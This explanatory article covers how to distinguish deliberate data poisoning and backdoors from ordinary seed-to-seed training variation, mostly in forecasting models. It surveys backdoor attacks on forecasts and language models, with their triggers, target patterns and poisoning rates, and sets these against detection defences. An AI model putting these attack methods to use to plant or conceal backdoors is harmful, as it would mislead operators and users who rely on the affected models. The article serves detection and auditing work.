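# Telling deliberate model poisoning from ordinary training variation

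## What could explain a difference between two trained models?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules. Training starts from a large collection of numbers, the model's weights, and adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The recipe is everything that governs this process apart from the data, including the architecture, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment. A training run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one model.

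Chance affects almost every neural network training run. The weights start at random values, the examples arrive in shuffled order, and many training recipes also switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). A single number, the seed, fixes these choices. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that runs that differ only in the seed can produce substantially different models, although the seed has a negligible effect on simpler methods such as logistic regression. Even with a fixed seed, a run may not repeat exactly, because of unpredictable parallel computation and numerical issues (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*). Training variation means all the differences that arise when the data and the recipe stay the same and only seeds, hardware or software behaviour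 differ.

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks that degrade a model overall from attacks that change its output on a small set of inputs. Backdoor poisoning is the second kind. The attacker plants a behaviour, the backdoor, that appears when the input has a particular feature, the trigger, and the model's other behaviour stays mostly the same. The taxonomy also covers attackers who interfere with the training process itself. A poisoned model is one produced by any such tampering. A clean model is trained on data known or assumed to contain no poison, and a suspect model is one that has not yet been identified as poisoned or clean.

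Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, built a very simple backdoor. They took small greyscale images of handwritten digits and of clothing, stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of some training images, and relabelled those images as class 0. They then stamped the same square on test images from other classes and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those images that the model put in class 0. It ranged from 96.7 to 100 percent. Accuracy on unstamped digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and rose slightly in three of the nine digit conditions. Checking only ordinary accuracy on the digits would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

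A forecasting model outputs a series of future values instead of a class, so the attacker tries to make the forecast follow a chosen shape, called the target pattern. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the poisoned training examples as Y = Y₀ + TΔ, where Y₀ is the true continuation of the series, T is 1 if the history ends with the trigger and 0 otherwise, and Δ is the distortion the attacker adds. They measure the result as the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. The subtraction is needed because a forecast can resemble the target pattern for ordinary reasons. If a model's attack success rate is 30 percent with the trigger and 28 percent without it, the trigger accounts for only 2 percentage points.

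### Three explanations for 1.6 megawatts

In an invented example, a network operator uses a model to forecast electricity demand at 300 substations. The operator has one suspect version of the model and several clean versions that differ only in their random seeds. At one substation, the suspect version predicts 1.6 megawatts more than the clean versions do on average. The setting is realistic enough, since *Mind the Intention* (2026) develops backdoor attacks on the kind of forecast that guides the operation of electricity distribution networks.

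The gap may be training variation. The clean versions also differ from one another at this substation, and the suspect may be an ordinary run that happened to come out high there.

Somebody may also have changed the data or the training recipe without meaning harm. Engineers may have corrected a faulty meter, or added a year of records in which a factory near the substation expanded. Innocent changes can also produce behaviour that looks planted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that users could select, made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style,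 which unintentionally favoured creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited, this signal scored outputs with such words higher than outputs without them. An outsider who saw only the outputs would have found an odd behaviour tied to a particular instruction in the input, which is very close to the description of a backdoor and its trigger.

The remaining explanation is deliberate poisoning. Companies have accused insiders of sabotaging training. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training (Fortune, 2024). Social media posts about the case described injected code and altered parameters, which would be tampering with the training process rather than the data.

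A trigger-like response does not by itself prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models have such responses too. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The ball works as a trigger although no attacker has touched the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most of the injected backdoor attacks it considers have natural counterparts in models that nobody had poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy states that, without some further assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

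### What a difference consists of

A little bookkeeping helps to keep the explanations apart. For any model and any input *x*,

**output on *x* = average output of the recipe on *x* + effect of the changed data on *x* + deviation of this run on *x***

The average output of the recipe is the mean output over many runs on the clean data, each with a fresh seed. The effect of the changed data is how much that mean would shift if every run used the changed data instead. This effect is zero for a clean model, and it includes any change someone also made to the recipe. The deviation is the difference between this particular run's output and the mean of all runs like it. The deviations average to zero over many runs, so the equation holds by definition for any network.

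Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, studying how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. They note that some training examples drastically change that distribution without necessarily moving its mean. If the mean didn't move, the effect term in the equation above would be zero, and the change would appear only as larger or oddly shaped deviations.

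Training variation belongs to the deviation term. An innocent change and a deliberate poisoning both belong to the effect term. Measuring outputs can show that the effect is not zero, but the equation has no term for why somebody changed the data, so evidence of that has to come from elsewhere. Natural triggers such as the tennis ball belong to the recipe's average output. If every clean model reacts to the ball in the same way, comparing the suspect with the clean models cancels out that reaction.

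The effect also depends on the input *x*, very strongly for a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned language models that had gone through the later stages of training produced the attacker's output on 0.0 percent of ordinary prompts in a test of shell commands. Comparing models on ordinary inputs can therefore miss the poisoning, even in a thoroughly poisoned model.

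### Why one clean model and one suspect are not enough

Subtract a single clean model's output from a single suspect model's output on the same input. The average output of the recipe drops out, and what remains is

**difference = effect of the changed data + suspect run's deviation − clean run's deviation**

Only the gap is measured. The size of the effect and each run's distance from its average are unknown. Suppose the operator had only one clean version and the gap was again 1.6 megawatts. An effect of 1.6 megawatts would produce that gap if both runs had landed exactly on their averages. The same gap would appear with no effect if the suspect run had landed 0.9 megawatts above its average and the clean run 0.7 below. The two forecasts give no reason to prefer either explanation.

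When there are many clean versions, their deviations average towards zero, and their scatter shows how far a clean run typically strays at this substation. The suspect's own deviation doesn't average out, because there is still only one suspect run. The 1.6 megawatts is then any effect of poisoning plus that deviation, in unknown proportion, and the operator can ask whether a deviation of that size would be unusual for a clean run.

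Testing the same two models on more days measures those models more precisely, but it doesn't show how a third training run would have come out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and compared recipes by their scores on a test. For several weeks they blamed disappointing scores on their training data and built five more datasets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. They write that they had been "comparing interventions against zero", on the untested assumption that the noise was zero. They liken the missing step to measuring one object twice, to learn the ruler's precision, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

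Variation between random seeds can also make backdoor experiments hard to interpret. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in small add-on sets of weights for language models. With one run at each setting, attack success jumped from 1.7 percent at 10 poisoned examples to 100 percent at 25. This could be a real threshold, or a gradual rise that looked abrupt because of the seeds used. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty and follows up with a finer sweep using several seeds.

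A single control run can sometimes be strong evidence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has one clean run for each model size, and the attack success rate in those clean models was 0.0 percent on every test at every stage of training. A clean model is very unlikely to produce an attacker's chosen output by chance, so there is good reason to expect a second clean run to give zero too. A single control run is less informative for forecasts, because clean models differ slightly in the megawatts they predict at every substation, and a modest planted shift can fall within that variation.

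### The experimenter and the auditor

How well someone can separate the poison's effect from the deviations of ordinary training depends on what they know and what data they have. An experimenter who planted the poison knows the trigger, so she can compare forecasts with and without it. She also has both the clean and the poisoned data, so she can train more models on each. Over many runs, the deviations on both sides average towards zero and the effect remains.

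Repeating training runs can take a lot of computation. For *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors in models that match images to captions. They trained 32 models for each configuration, and testing three poisoning rates took about 10,000 hours of processor time. They had reason to repeat their runs, because the same poison does not always work. In a network with 5 million parameters, their measure of backdoor strength was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, while in one with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Poisoned runs may therefore vary more or less than clean runs, and in a small network the variation can be large enough to hide the attack altogether.

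An approach that takes less compute is to give the clean and poisoned runs the same seed, in the hope that their deviations cancel. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), on backdoors in models of DNA sequences, uses this design to attribute any difference in behaviour to the poison alone. The design removes differences in starting weights and in the clean examples each model sees. But the deviations cancel only if runs with the same seed still stray in the same direction after some of the data has changed.

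In a scenario from Berta and colleagues, the auditor is a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a commercial training service and has to decide whether the provider put a backdoor in the model it delivers. The authority chose the data and knows the training recipe, but it does not know the trigger. It can train a reference pool of fewer than 30 models, some clean and some with backdoors it planted itself, and check which group the delivered model resembles. It cannot require an exact match with its own clean models, because even an honest provider could not promise one. Berta and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can exploit the permitted differences to poison the model.

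Other auditors have less to work with. The defender in Obioma and colleagues' study has a data series that may be poisoned, but no clean data or reference model for comparison. Someone who downloads a trained forecasting model may have only the suspect model.

In the substation case, an experimenter knows in advance which of the 300 forecasts should change and what trigger should change it. An auditor who has clean versions of the model finds the 1.6-megawatt gap only after checking all 300 forecasts, and the largest of 300 gaps is bound to look striking. An auditor who has only the suspect model cannot calculate the gap, because it is measured from the average of the clean versions.

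## How much do models differ when only the random seed changes?

Whether a gap of 1.6 megawatts is unusual depends on how much clean runs of the same recipe normally differ. The most thorough measurements come from image recognition, where researchers can train small networks thousands of times. The recent figures below for forecasting models are based on three to five runs per recipe.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He repeated the training 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, or full passes through the training images, the networks classified an average of 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run lands from that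 average, was about 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

### Why tiny changes grow

Besides random starting weights and shuffled examples, many training recipes use data augmentation, which randomly changes the training examples, such as by mirroring a photograph or shifting it by two pixels. Parallel processors also do not always add numbers in the same order, and because computers round each result, a different order can change the last digits.

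In a long training run, any one source of randomness is enough to produce all of the variation between models. Jordan tested this by giving starting weights, data order and augmentation a separate seed each. After one epoch, varying a single source produced 25 to 40 percent less variance than varying all three, so each source was still adding its own share. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points over 4,000 runs, and varying all three gave 0.160, a difference that could easily be chance.

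Small differences between runs can grow during training because each step calculates an adjustment from the current weights, so runs with slightly different weights make slightly different adjustments. Jordan's 64-epoch recipe repeats this about 6,400 times. A neural network also has many different sets of weights that fit the training data well, so two runs that have drifted apart need not come back together. By contrast, when Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear model with a single best solution on the same photographs, the standard deviation was below 0.01 points.

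Jordan reports that Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in the starting weights and got as much variation as between runs with different seeds. Jordan ran a similar test, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 and keeping the seed the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of the test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds.

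The result depends on training length. In short runs, models disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of images when they differed only by the altered weight, compared with about 8.5 percent when they had different seeds, so the effect of the small change had not yet fully developed. Altering the weight later in training also produced less disagreement.

Jordan saw a similar effect when he changed only the first batch of training examples, or only the numerical precision of the first step. Rounding differences or a few changed examples can therefore matter about as much as a new seed. Because poisoning also changes the training data, giving a clean and a poisoned run the same seed may not cancel out the random variation between them.

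### Steady averages and unsteady outputs

A disagreement rate of 5.19 percent means two networks give different answers on about 520 of the 10,000 test images, but the accuracies of two fully trained networks usually differ by only about 0.2 points, or 20 images. Most of the disagreements cancel out in the accuracy figures because each network is right on some images that the other gets wrong.

One of Jordan's test images shows how unstable a single output can be. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2 percent classified it correctly. If we pick two of these networks at random, the chance that one is right and the other wrong is

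**2 × 0.362 × 0.638 ≈ 0.46**

Two clean models that differ only in their random seeds give different predictions for this image 46 percent of the time, although their overall accuracies are almost the same.

The average stays steady because errors on different images are nearly independent of one another. A second image was classified correctly by 60.7 percent of the networks. If the two images were independent, 21.97 percent of networks should get both right, and 21.83 percent did. The test accuracy then behaves like the average of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own odds:

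**standard deviation of accuracy = (1/n) × √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all n images)**

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong. For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

A seed that gives unusually high accuracy on one set of test images mostly loses that advantage on another. Jordan split the test set in half and took the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimates that if the networks could be tested on unlimited new photographs of the same kind, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

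Someone looking for poison therefore needs to know how much ordinary variation to expect for the particular output. A wrong answer would be much more suspicious on an image that thousands of clean networks all get right than on the image that 36.2 percent of networks get right, where it is no evidence of poisoning.

The same arithmetic applies to the 300 substations. Suppose clean forecasts at each substation have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and the deviations at different substations are independent. The average forecast over all the substations would then have a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.06 megawatts. The suspect's gap of 1.6 megawatts is 1.6 standard deviations for a single substation, which is unremarkable. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the average instead would wrongly make it nearly 28 standard deviations. Real substations share weather and holidays,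 so their deviations may well be correlated, and the average would then vary more than this calculation suggests.

### Forecasting models

Forecasting studies usually report the spread of a model's average error. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025) introduce a forecasting model called EntroPE in *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*. They train it with five seeds on each of five datasets, keeping its main settings fixed. The four ETT datasets record the load and temperature of electricity transformers, hourly (ETTh) or every 15 minutes (ETTm). The fifth contains weather measurements. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the mean squared error across the five runs. Each column is a horizon, the number of time steps ahead the model forecasts.

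| Dataset | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 0.430 ± 0.001 | 0.460 ± 0.004 | 0.468 ± 0.013 |
| ETTh2 | 0.333 ± 0.005 | 0.409 ± 0.007 | 0.405 ± 0.004 | 0.442 ± 0.012 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 ± 0.006 | 0.384 ± 0.003 | 0.413 ± 0.007 | 0.473 ± 0.006 |
| ETTm2 | 0.189 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.005 | 0.336 ± 0.007 | 0.432 ± 0.010 |
| Weather | 0.172 ± 0.001 | 0.217 ± 0.000 | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.001 |

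On ETTh1, the standard deviation is about 1 percent of the error at 96 steps and nearly 3 percent at 720. Results on ETTh2 and ETTm2 also vary most at the longest horizon. ETTm1 shows no such trend, and the weather forecasts hardly vary at any horizon. Each number comes from only five runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The variation between seeds also depends on the architecture. Abeywickrama and colleagues also compared five forecasting models on seven datasets with three seeds each, averaging the error over the four horizons. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.005 or less in 34 of the 35 combinations. The exception was HDMixer on solar power data, at 0.011.

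These figures don't measure how much a single forecast varies across the clean models. Averaging over thousands of forecasts hides that variation, as it does with images. Squared error also ignores direction. If the true demand is 40 megawatts, forecasts of 39 and 41 have the same squared error, although they are 2 megawatts apart. To measure the variation, the operator has to compare the clean models' forecasts for the substation and hour in question.

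*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with nearly equal average errors can behave very differently on unusual inputs. The researchers trained five architectures on four datasets with three seeds, then corrupted the input histories with eight kinds of simulated sensor fault, such as noise, drift or missing readings. For each model, they divided the error under its worst fault by its error on clean input. This ratio varied by at most 0.118 between seeds in 18 of the 20 combinations of architecture and dataset.

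The largest exception was PatchTST, a widely used forecasting architecture, on air-quality data from Beijing. Its ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. On clean input the three models had errors of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, so an ordinary test would not have singled out the second one. The fault that degraded the second model's forecasts most was a spike lasting a single time step. An auditor who found that such a spike did far more damage to this model's forecasts than to those of the other two might well suspect a trigger, although nobody had planted one.

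In this benchmark, the seed also affects the search for good training settings. The search at the second seed settled on a wider network and a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) than the other two. Windmann and colleagues looked at 14 configurations from that search whose errors on validation data were within 3 percent of the best. The four with the outlier's width and learning rate had an average ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. Much of the outlier's behaviour therefore probably comes from an innocent change in settings. An auditor who repeats only the final training run, with the settings already chosen, would miss this source of variation.

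One large study seems to suggest that the random seed hardly matters in financial forecasting. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine architectures on twelve series of currency, cryptocurrency and share-index prices, with three seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 0.04 percent of the variance in forecast error.

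The seed's 0.04 percent is a share of the total variance, which includes very large differences between architectures. On the currency series, the worst architecture's error was about 33 times the best one's. These differences are irrelevant to an auditor, who normally compares models of the same architecture. The calculation also divides the variance between architecture, seed and a remainder, and the seed's share reflects only what a particular seed number does consistently, for example if seed 123 gave higher errors with every architecture. A single unusual run adds mainly to the remainder, so individual runs could still differ noticeably even though the seed's share is only 0.04 percent.

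### A noise floor for a language model

In their Greek reasoning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters, meaning they trained an existing model further on new data. Three runs of the same recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test, a spread of 7.7 points.

The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but this estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only three runs. The paper's 95 percent interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the scores are similar and the third is much lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter around an average. If so, someone who sees only a few good clean runs could misjudge how low a clean run can score.

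The low-scoring run was worse on some measures but not others. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and left out the requested final answer line 41 percent of the time, against 10 and 3 percent. All three models still reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

A new seed can even produce a change that looks targeted. Some of the logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one of their models again with a different seed, the share of true statements it labelled "true" fell from 84.7 to 17.3 percent. It labelled them "unknown" instead, and its results on false and unknown statements did not change. Someone who compared only these two versions could easily conclude that one had been sabotaged.

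These results concern fine-tuning on one kind of task, and they give no figure for language models trained from scratch.

### When to expect large variation

Short training is one cause of larger differences between runs. After 4 epochs instead of 64, the accuracies of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and the best and worst runs were 6.6 points apart. Most of this variation reflected real differences in quality, since he estimates that the standard deviation would still be 0.52 points on unlimited new photographs. If an auditor saves computation by training her clean models for less time than the suspect, their spread could be several times too wide and hide a real effect of poisoning.

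Other parts of the training recipe also affect the variance. Jordan weakened his training in two separate ways, by removing 80 percent of the training images or by removing the augmentation. Both reduced accuracy to about 87.5 percent, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as the runs with fewer images.

Fine-tuning results can vary much more between runs in one model than in a closely related one, so the spread measured on one is a poor guide to the other. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation due to the limited size of the test set, he estimated 0.21 and 2.08 points, a tenfold difference.

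Variation also grows when the test inputs differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. He estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, more than seven times as large. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had proposed, based on a simpler model, that this happens because a model's behaviour depends more on its starting weights when inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Jordan's results support this explanation.

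Clean models trained with different seeds may disagree more on inputs with a trigger than on ordinary ones, because a trigger is often something that rarely or never occurs in clean data, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph or an odd pattern at the end of a demand series. If an experimenter measures the spread of her clean models' forecasts only on ordinary days, she may underestimate how far a clean model's forecast can move when the trigger is present.

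## What does a planted backdoor do to a forecast?

Forecasting models often take in many related series (channels) at once, such as the demand at each of the operator's 300 substations. An attacker sets off a backdoor in such a model by putting the trigger in the recent history of some channels, and the target pattern then appears in the forecast.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many channels. The models read 12 time steps and predict the next 12. The trigger occupies the last 4 steps of the history, and the target pattern, a simple shape such as a cone or an upward trend, occupies the first 7 steps of the forecast. The attacker tampers with 30 percent of the channels, and the victim trains a model on the tampered series in the usual way.

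If the substations reported every 15 minutes, such a backdoor would make forecasts start at current demand and then bulge for an hour and three quarters. Forecasts for about 90 substations would show this bulge, and the other 210 would look normal. Lin and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in the first forecast after the trigger and weaker in later ones, which contain less of the pattern.

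Obioma and colleagues derive how large the distortion should be. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of what followed similar histories in its training data. After a triggered history, that average includes the attacker's distortion, so for an ideal model

**forecast after a trigger − average natural continuation = average distortion after such a trigger**

If the planted distortions at a substation range from 1.2 to 2.0 megawatts and average 1.6, the triggered forecast shifts by 1.6 megawatts. An attacker can vary the individual distortions, but this kind of backdoor needs a nonzero average. Real models only approximate this shift. In Lin and colleagues' tests on PEMS03, a set of traffic sensors, the average distance between forecast and target pattern fell from 39.86 to 14.05 with one architecture and only from 28.63 to 20.83 with another.

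### Delayed, longer and more costly distortions

Later attacks changed where an investigator would have to look. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDBA, an attack whose target pattern can start at any point in the forecast and at different times in different channels. In the paper's example, the forecast shows congestion earlier on the detour roads than on the main highway. Averaging the gap over all channels at one time step could blur such a pattern.

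*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the forecasts from 12 steps to as many as 720. The attacker runs the training, like the dishonest provider in Berta and colleagues' scenario. The trigger is in two channels, and the distorted forecast can be in a third, so an odd forecast at one substation may come from altered readings at another.

*Mind the Intention* describes GridTroj, an attack whose target pattern is chosen to damage the decisions based on a forecast. In one simulated case, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries charged too little in advance, and the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back electric vehicle charging. Across four test networks, decisions based on the forecasts cost on average 27.8 percent more than the best possible decisions under GridTroj, 17.2 percent more under the standard BackTime attack, and 3.1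 percent more with a clean model. The size of a forecast error is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm it causes, and an investigator may learn more by comparing the decisions that result from each model's forecasts.

The table shows what the four studies measured. Ordinary error is the mean absolute error on inputs without a trigger. Target error is the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the target pattern.

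| Attack | Data | Steps ahead | Ordinary error | Target error | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Three traffic datasets, weather, electricity transformers | 12 | PEMS03: 17.27 clean, 18.23 poisoned | PEMS03: 35.62 clean, 17.52 poisoned | Averages of three seeds |
| TDBA | Three traffic datasets, weather, electricity transformers | 12 | PEMS03: 18.32 poisoned, no clean model in the main comparison | PEMS03: 17.21 poisoned | Averages of three runs |
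| BadTime | Four transformer datasets, electricity use, weather, exchange rates | 96 to 720 | 0.7 percent higher than clean on average | 0.72 clean, 0.29 poisoned on average | One seed in the main tests, three in tests of the attack's components |
| GridTroj | Renewable power on four test networks | 96 | 33-node network: 0.163 clean, 0.172 poisoned | Mainly reports operating damage instead | No repeated runs reported |

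The TDBA figures are for the version that did better on PEMS03. GridTroj's results are averaged over 200 operating scenarios for each task and network, but this does not replace repeated training runs.

### What ordinary accuracy reveals

A backdoor can shift a forecast towards the target pattern by far more than training variation does. When Xiang and colleagues repeated one BadTime configuration with three seeds, the target error averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.026, compared with 0.781 for the clean model.

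Ordinary error is much less informative. In the same test, it averaged 0.437 for the poisoned models, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and was 0.424 for the clean model. The clean figure comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much clean models vary, although the gap is large relative to the poisoned models' standard deviation.

BackTime's ordinary error was higher than the clean model's on two of the five datasets and lower on the other three. On the weather data, it was a third lower. Tampering with training data is unlikely to improve a weather forecast that much, so unstable training may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested several attacks on weather data. With the TimesNet architecture, the ordinary error ranged from 12.93 to 26.91 depending on the attack, while with two other architectures it stayed between 8.31 and 11.19.

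Some backdoors visibly harm ordinary forecasts. When Obioma and colleagues reproduced BackTime with six architectures, models trained on the clean series averaged 10.7 percent less ordinary error than the poisoned models. On electricity data, the average error was 369 for the clean models and 611 for the poisoned ones. A rise in ordinary error can therefore be a reason to investigate, although many innocent data faults would also cause one.

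Normal accuracy doesn't show that a model is free of a backdoor either. Xiang and colleagues tried to remove BadTime by disabling little-used parts of the network, training it further on clean data, or both. These repairs removed between 12 and 98 percent of the backdoor's effect. The ordinary error stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's in every case, so it didn't show which repairs had worked.

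### Clean models also react to triggers

A trigger changes the recent history, which a sound forecasting model is supposed to respond to. A sudden rise in the last four readings may lead any model, backdoored or not, to predict higher demand.

Obioma and colleagues measured how forecasts react to a trigger by counting a forecast as a success for the attacker if it was closer to the target pattern than to what actually happened next. BackTime's trigger raised the attack success rate by 0.644 in poisoned models and by 0.115 in clean ones. TDBA's trigger raised it by 0.185 in poisoned models and by 0.207 in clean ones, so by this measure the poisoned models reacted no more strongly than the clean ones.

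The TDBA result shows why an experimenter has to compare triggered and untriggered inputs in both models. An experimenter who tested only the poisoned model would see the success rate rise from 0.355 to 0.540 with the trigger and might attribute the whole increase to the poison.

The reaction also depends on the architecture. One of the six, Informer, barely responded to BackTime's trigger even after poisoning. Another, iTransformer, responded even when trained on clean data. Clean models used for comparison should therefore have the same architecture as the suspect model.

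### Finding the poison in the training data

General-purpose anomaly detectors do badly at finding these attacks. Lin and colleagues ran two of them on data poisoned by BackTime, and the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences, most of them designed for models that sort inputs into classes. Three of the defences check live inputs for triggers, and the best of these three scored only 0.551 on the same scale. The paper gives two reasons why such defences struggle with forecasts. The attacker usually poisons only some channels, so a defence that judges all channels together is checking mostly clean data. The model also learns to fit poisoned examples about as closely as clean ones within a few passes through the data, so methods that look for examples with an unusual training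 error fail.

Their own defence, TimeGuard, checks each channel separately and starts training only on stretches of data that pass two tests. One test rejects stretches that closely resemble many others, because poisoned stretches tend to be near copies. The other uses a second model to reconstruct the history from the future, which tends to be harder for poisoned stretches because the attacker plants a link from trigger to target but not necessarily from target to trigger. TimeGuard gradually adds more data as training continues.

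On PEMS03, TimeGuard raised BackTime's target error from 14.2 to 39.3, while ordinary error rose by 2.5 percent. On transformer data, target error rose from 0.81 to 1.44, but ordinary error rose by 14 percent. A higher target error helps the defender only if the forecasts are still accurate. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "false wins", in which forecasts move away from the target because the model has become worse at forecasting in general.

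TimeGuard produces a safer model but doesn't list the poisoned channels. SafeTime, the defence in Obioma and colleagues' study, lists them before any model is trained. It relies on the average distortion in the equation above, because an attacker has to repeat something across many poisoned events to teach a model the target pattern.

SafeTime first looks for moments when a channel moves unusually for the time of day. It then checks whether the shapes around those moments resemble one another more than shapes at the same time on other days, so that it doesn't flag every morning rush hour. Next, it predicts each channel from the others and tests whether the repeated shape remains in the prediction error. Finally, it replaces the training targets of flagged channels with estimates from the unflagged ones.

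In the main tests, against BackTime and TDBA, SafeTime found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. Models trained on the repaired data had almost no backdoor left. SafeTime reduced BackTime's effect from 0.644 to 0.013, while TimeGuard reduced it to 0.181. These are averages over three seeds and six architectures. Before repair, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.009 between seeds, but averaging over architectures hides some of the variation between individual runs.

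On completely clean data, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 channels. Eight of these false flags were among the weather dataset's 21 channels, so a flag there would be weak evidence of poisoning. In the electricity data, it flagged 3 of 321 channels. At that rate, the network operator could expect about three false flags among its 300 substations even if nobody had tampered with the records. A factory that runs the same machine at irregular times might also leave a repeated shape in the data.

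A correct flag doesn't prove that the trained model has a working backdoor. In one test, Obioma and colleagues kept the triggers in the data but removed the distortion that followed them. SafeTime still flagged all 107 attacked channels, although the trigger's effect on the trained model was only 0.023. A working backdoor can also go undetected, as did one confined to a single electricity channel. Its effect was 0.542 before the repair and 0.495 after it.

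### Biased training data and altered live readings

Poisoning can also shift or degrade forecasts in general, without a trigger. Suppose several weather services build a shared temperature model by federated learning, in which each service trains on its own records and a central server combines the resulting weights. If one service deliberately lowered its recorded temperatures, the shared model could predict slightly low temperatures every day, perhaps in neighbouring regions too.

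Averaging the forecasts across substations makes this kind of poisoning easier to detect and a backdoor harder to detect. The standard deviation given earlier was 1 megawatt for a single substation and about 0.06 megawatts for the average over all 300. A poison that adds 0.3 megawatts everywhere is invisible at any single substation but moves the average by about 5 standard deviations. A backdoor that adds 3 megawatts at one substation moves the average by only 0.01 megawatts, even while the trigger is present. If a poison pushes some forecasts up and others down, the average forecast may not move at all, but the average size of the errors will rise.

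An attacker can also leave the model alone and alter the readings it receives. A weather model starts from current observations, so false satellite or station data can make a sound model produce a false forecast. *Mind the Intention* includes an attack on live inputs for comparison. This attack raised costs by 14.0 percent in the task where the backdoor raised them by 27.8 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the input attack was tested on an older type of forecasting model.

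A model given altered readings may still have a backdoor, because an attacker usually has to alter some readings to insert the trigger. Giving the same altered readings to clean models is a more useful test than restoring the true readings, which would return the forecast to normal with or without a backdoor.

| Cause | Suspect against clean models, ordinary inputs | Suspect against clean models, same altered inputs | Suspect with and without the alteration |
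|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Often no clear gap | Gap in the target channels if the alteration contains the trigger | Forecast moves towards the target pattern |
| Poisoning that affects all forecasts | Gap in the average forecast or the average error | Roughly the same gap as on ordinary inputs | No unusual change |
| Altered readings, sound model | Only training variation | Usually similar forecasts | Forecast changes, as it does in clean models |

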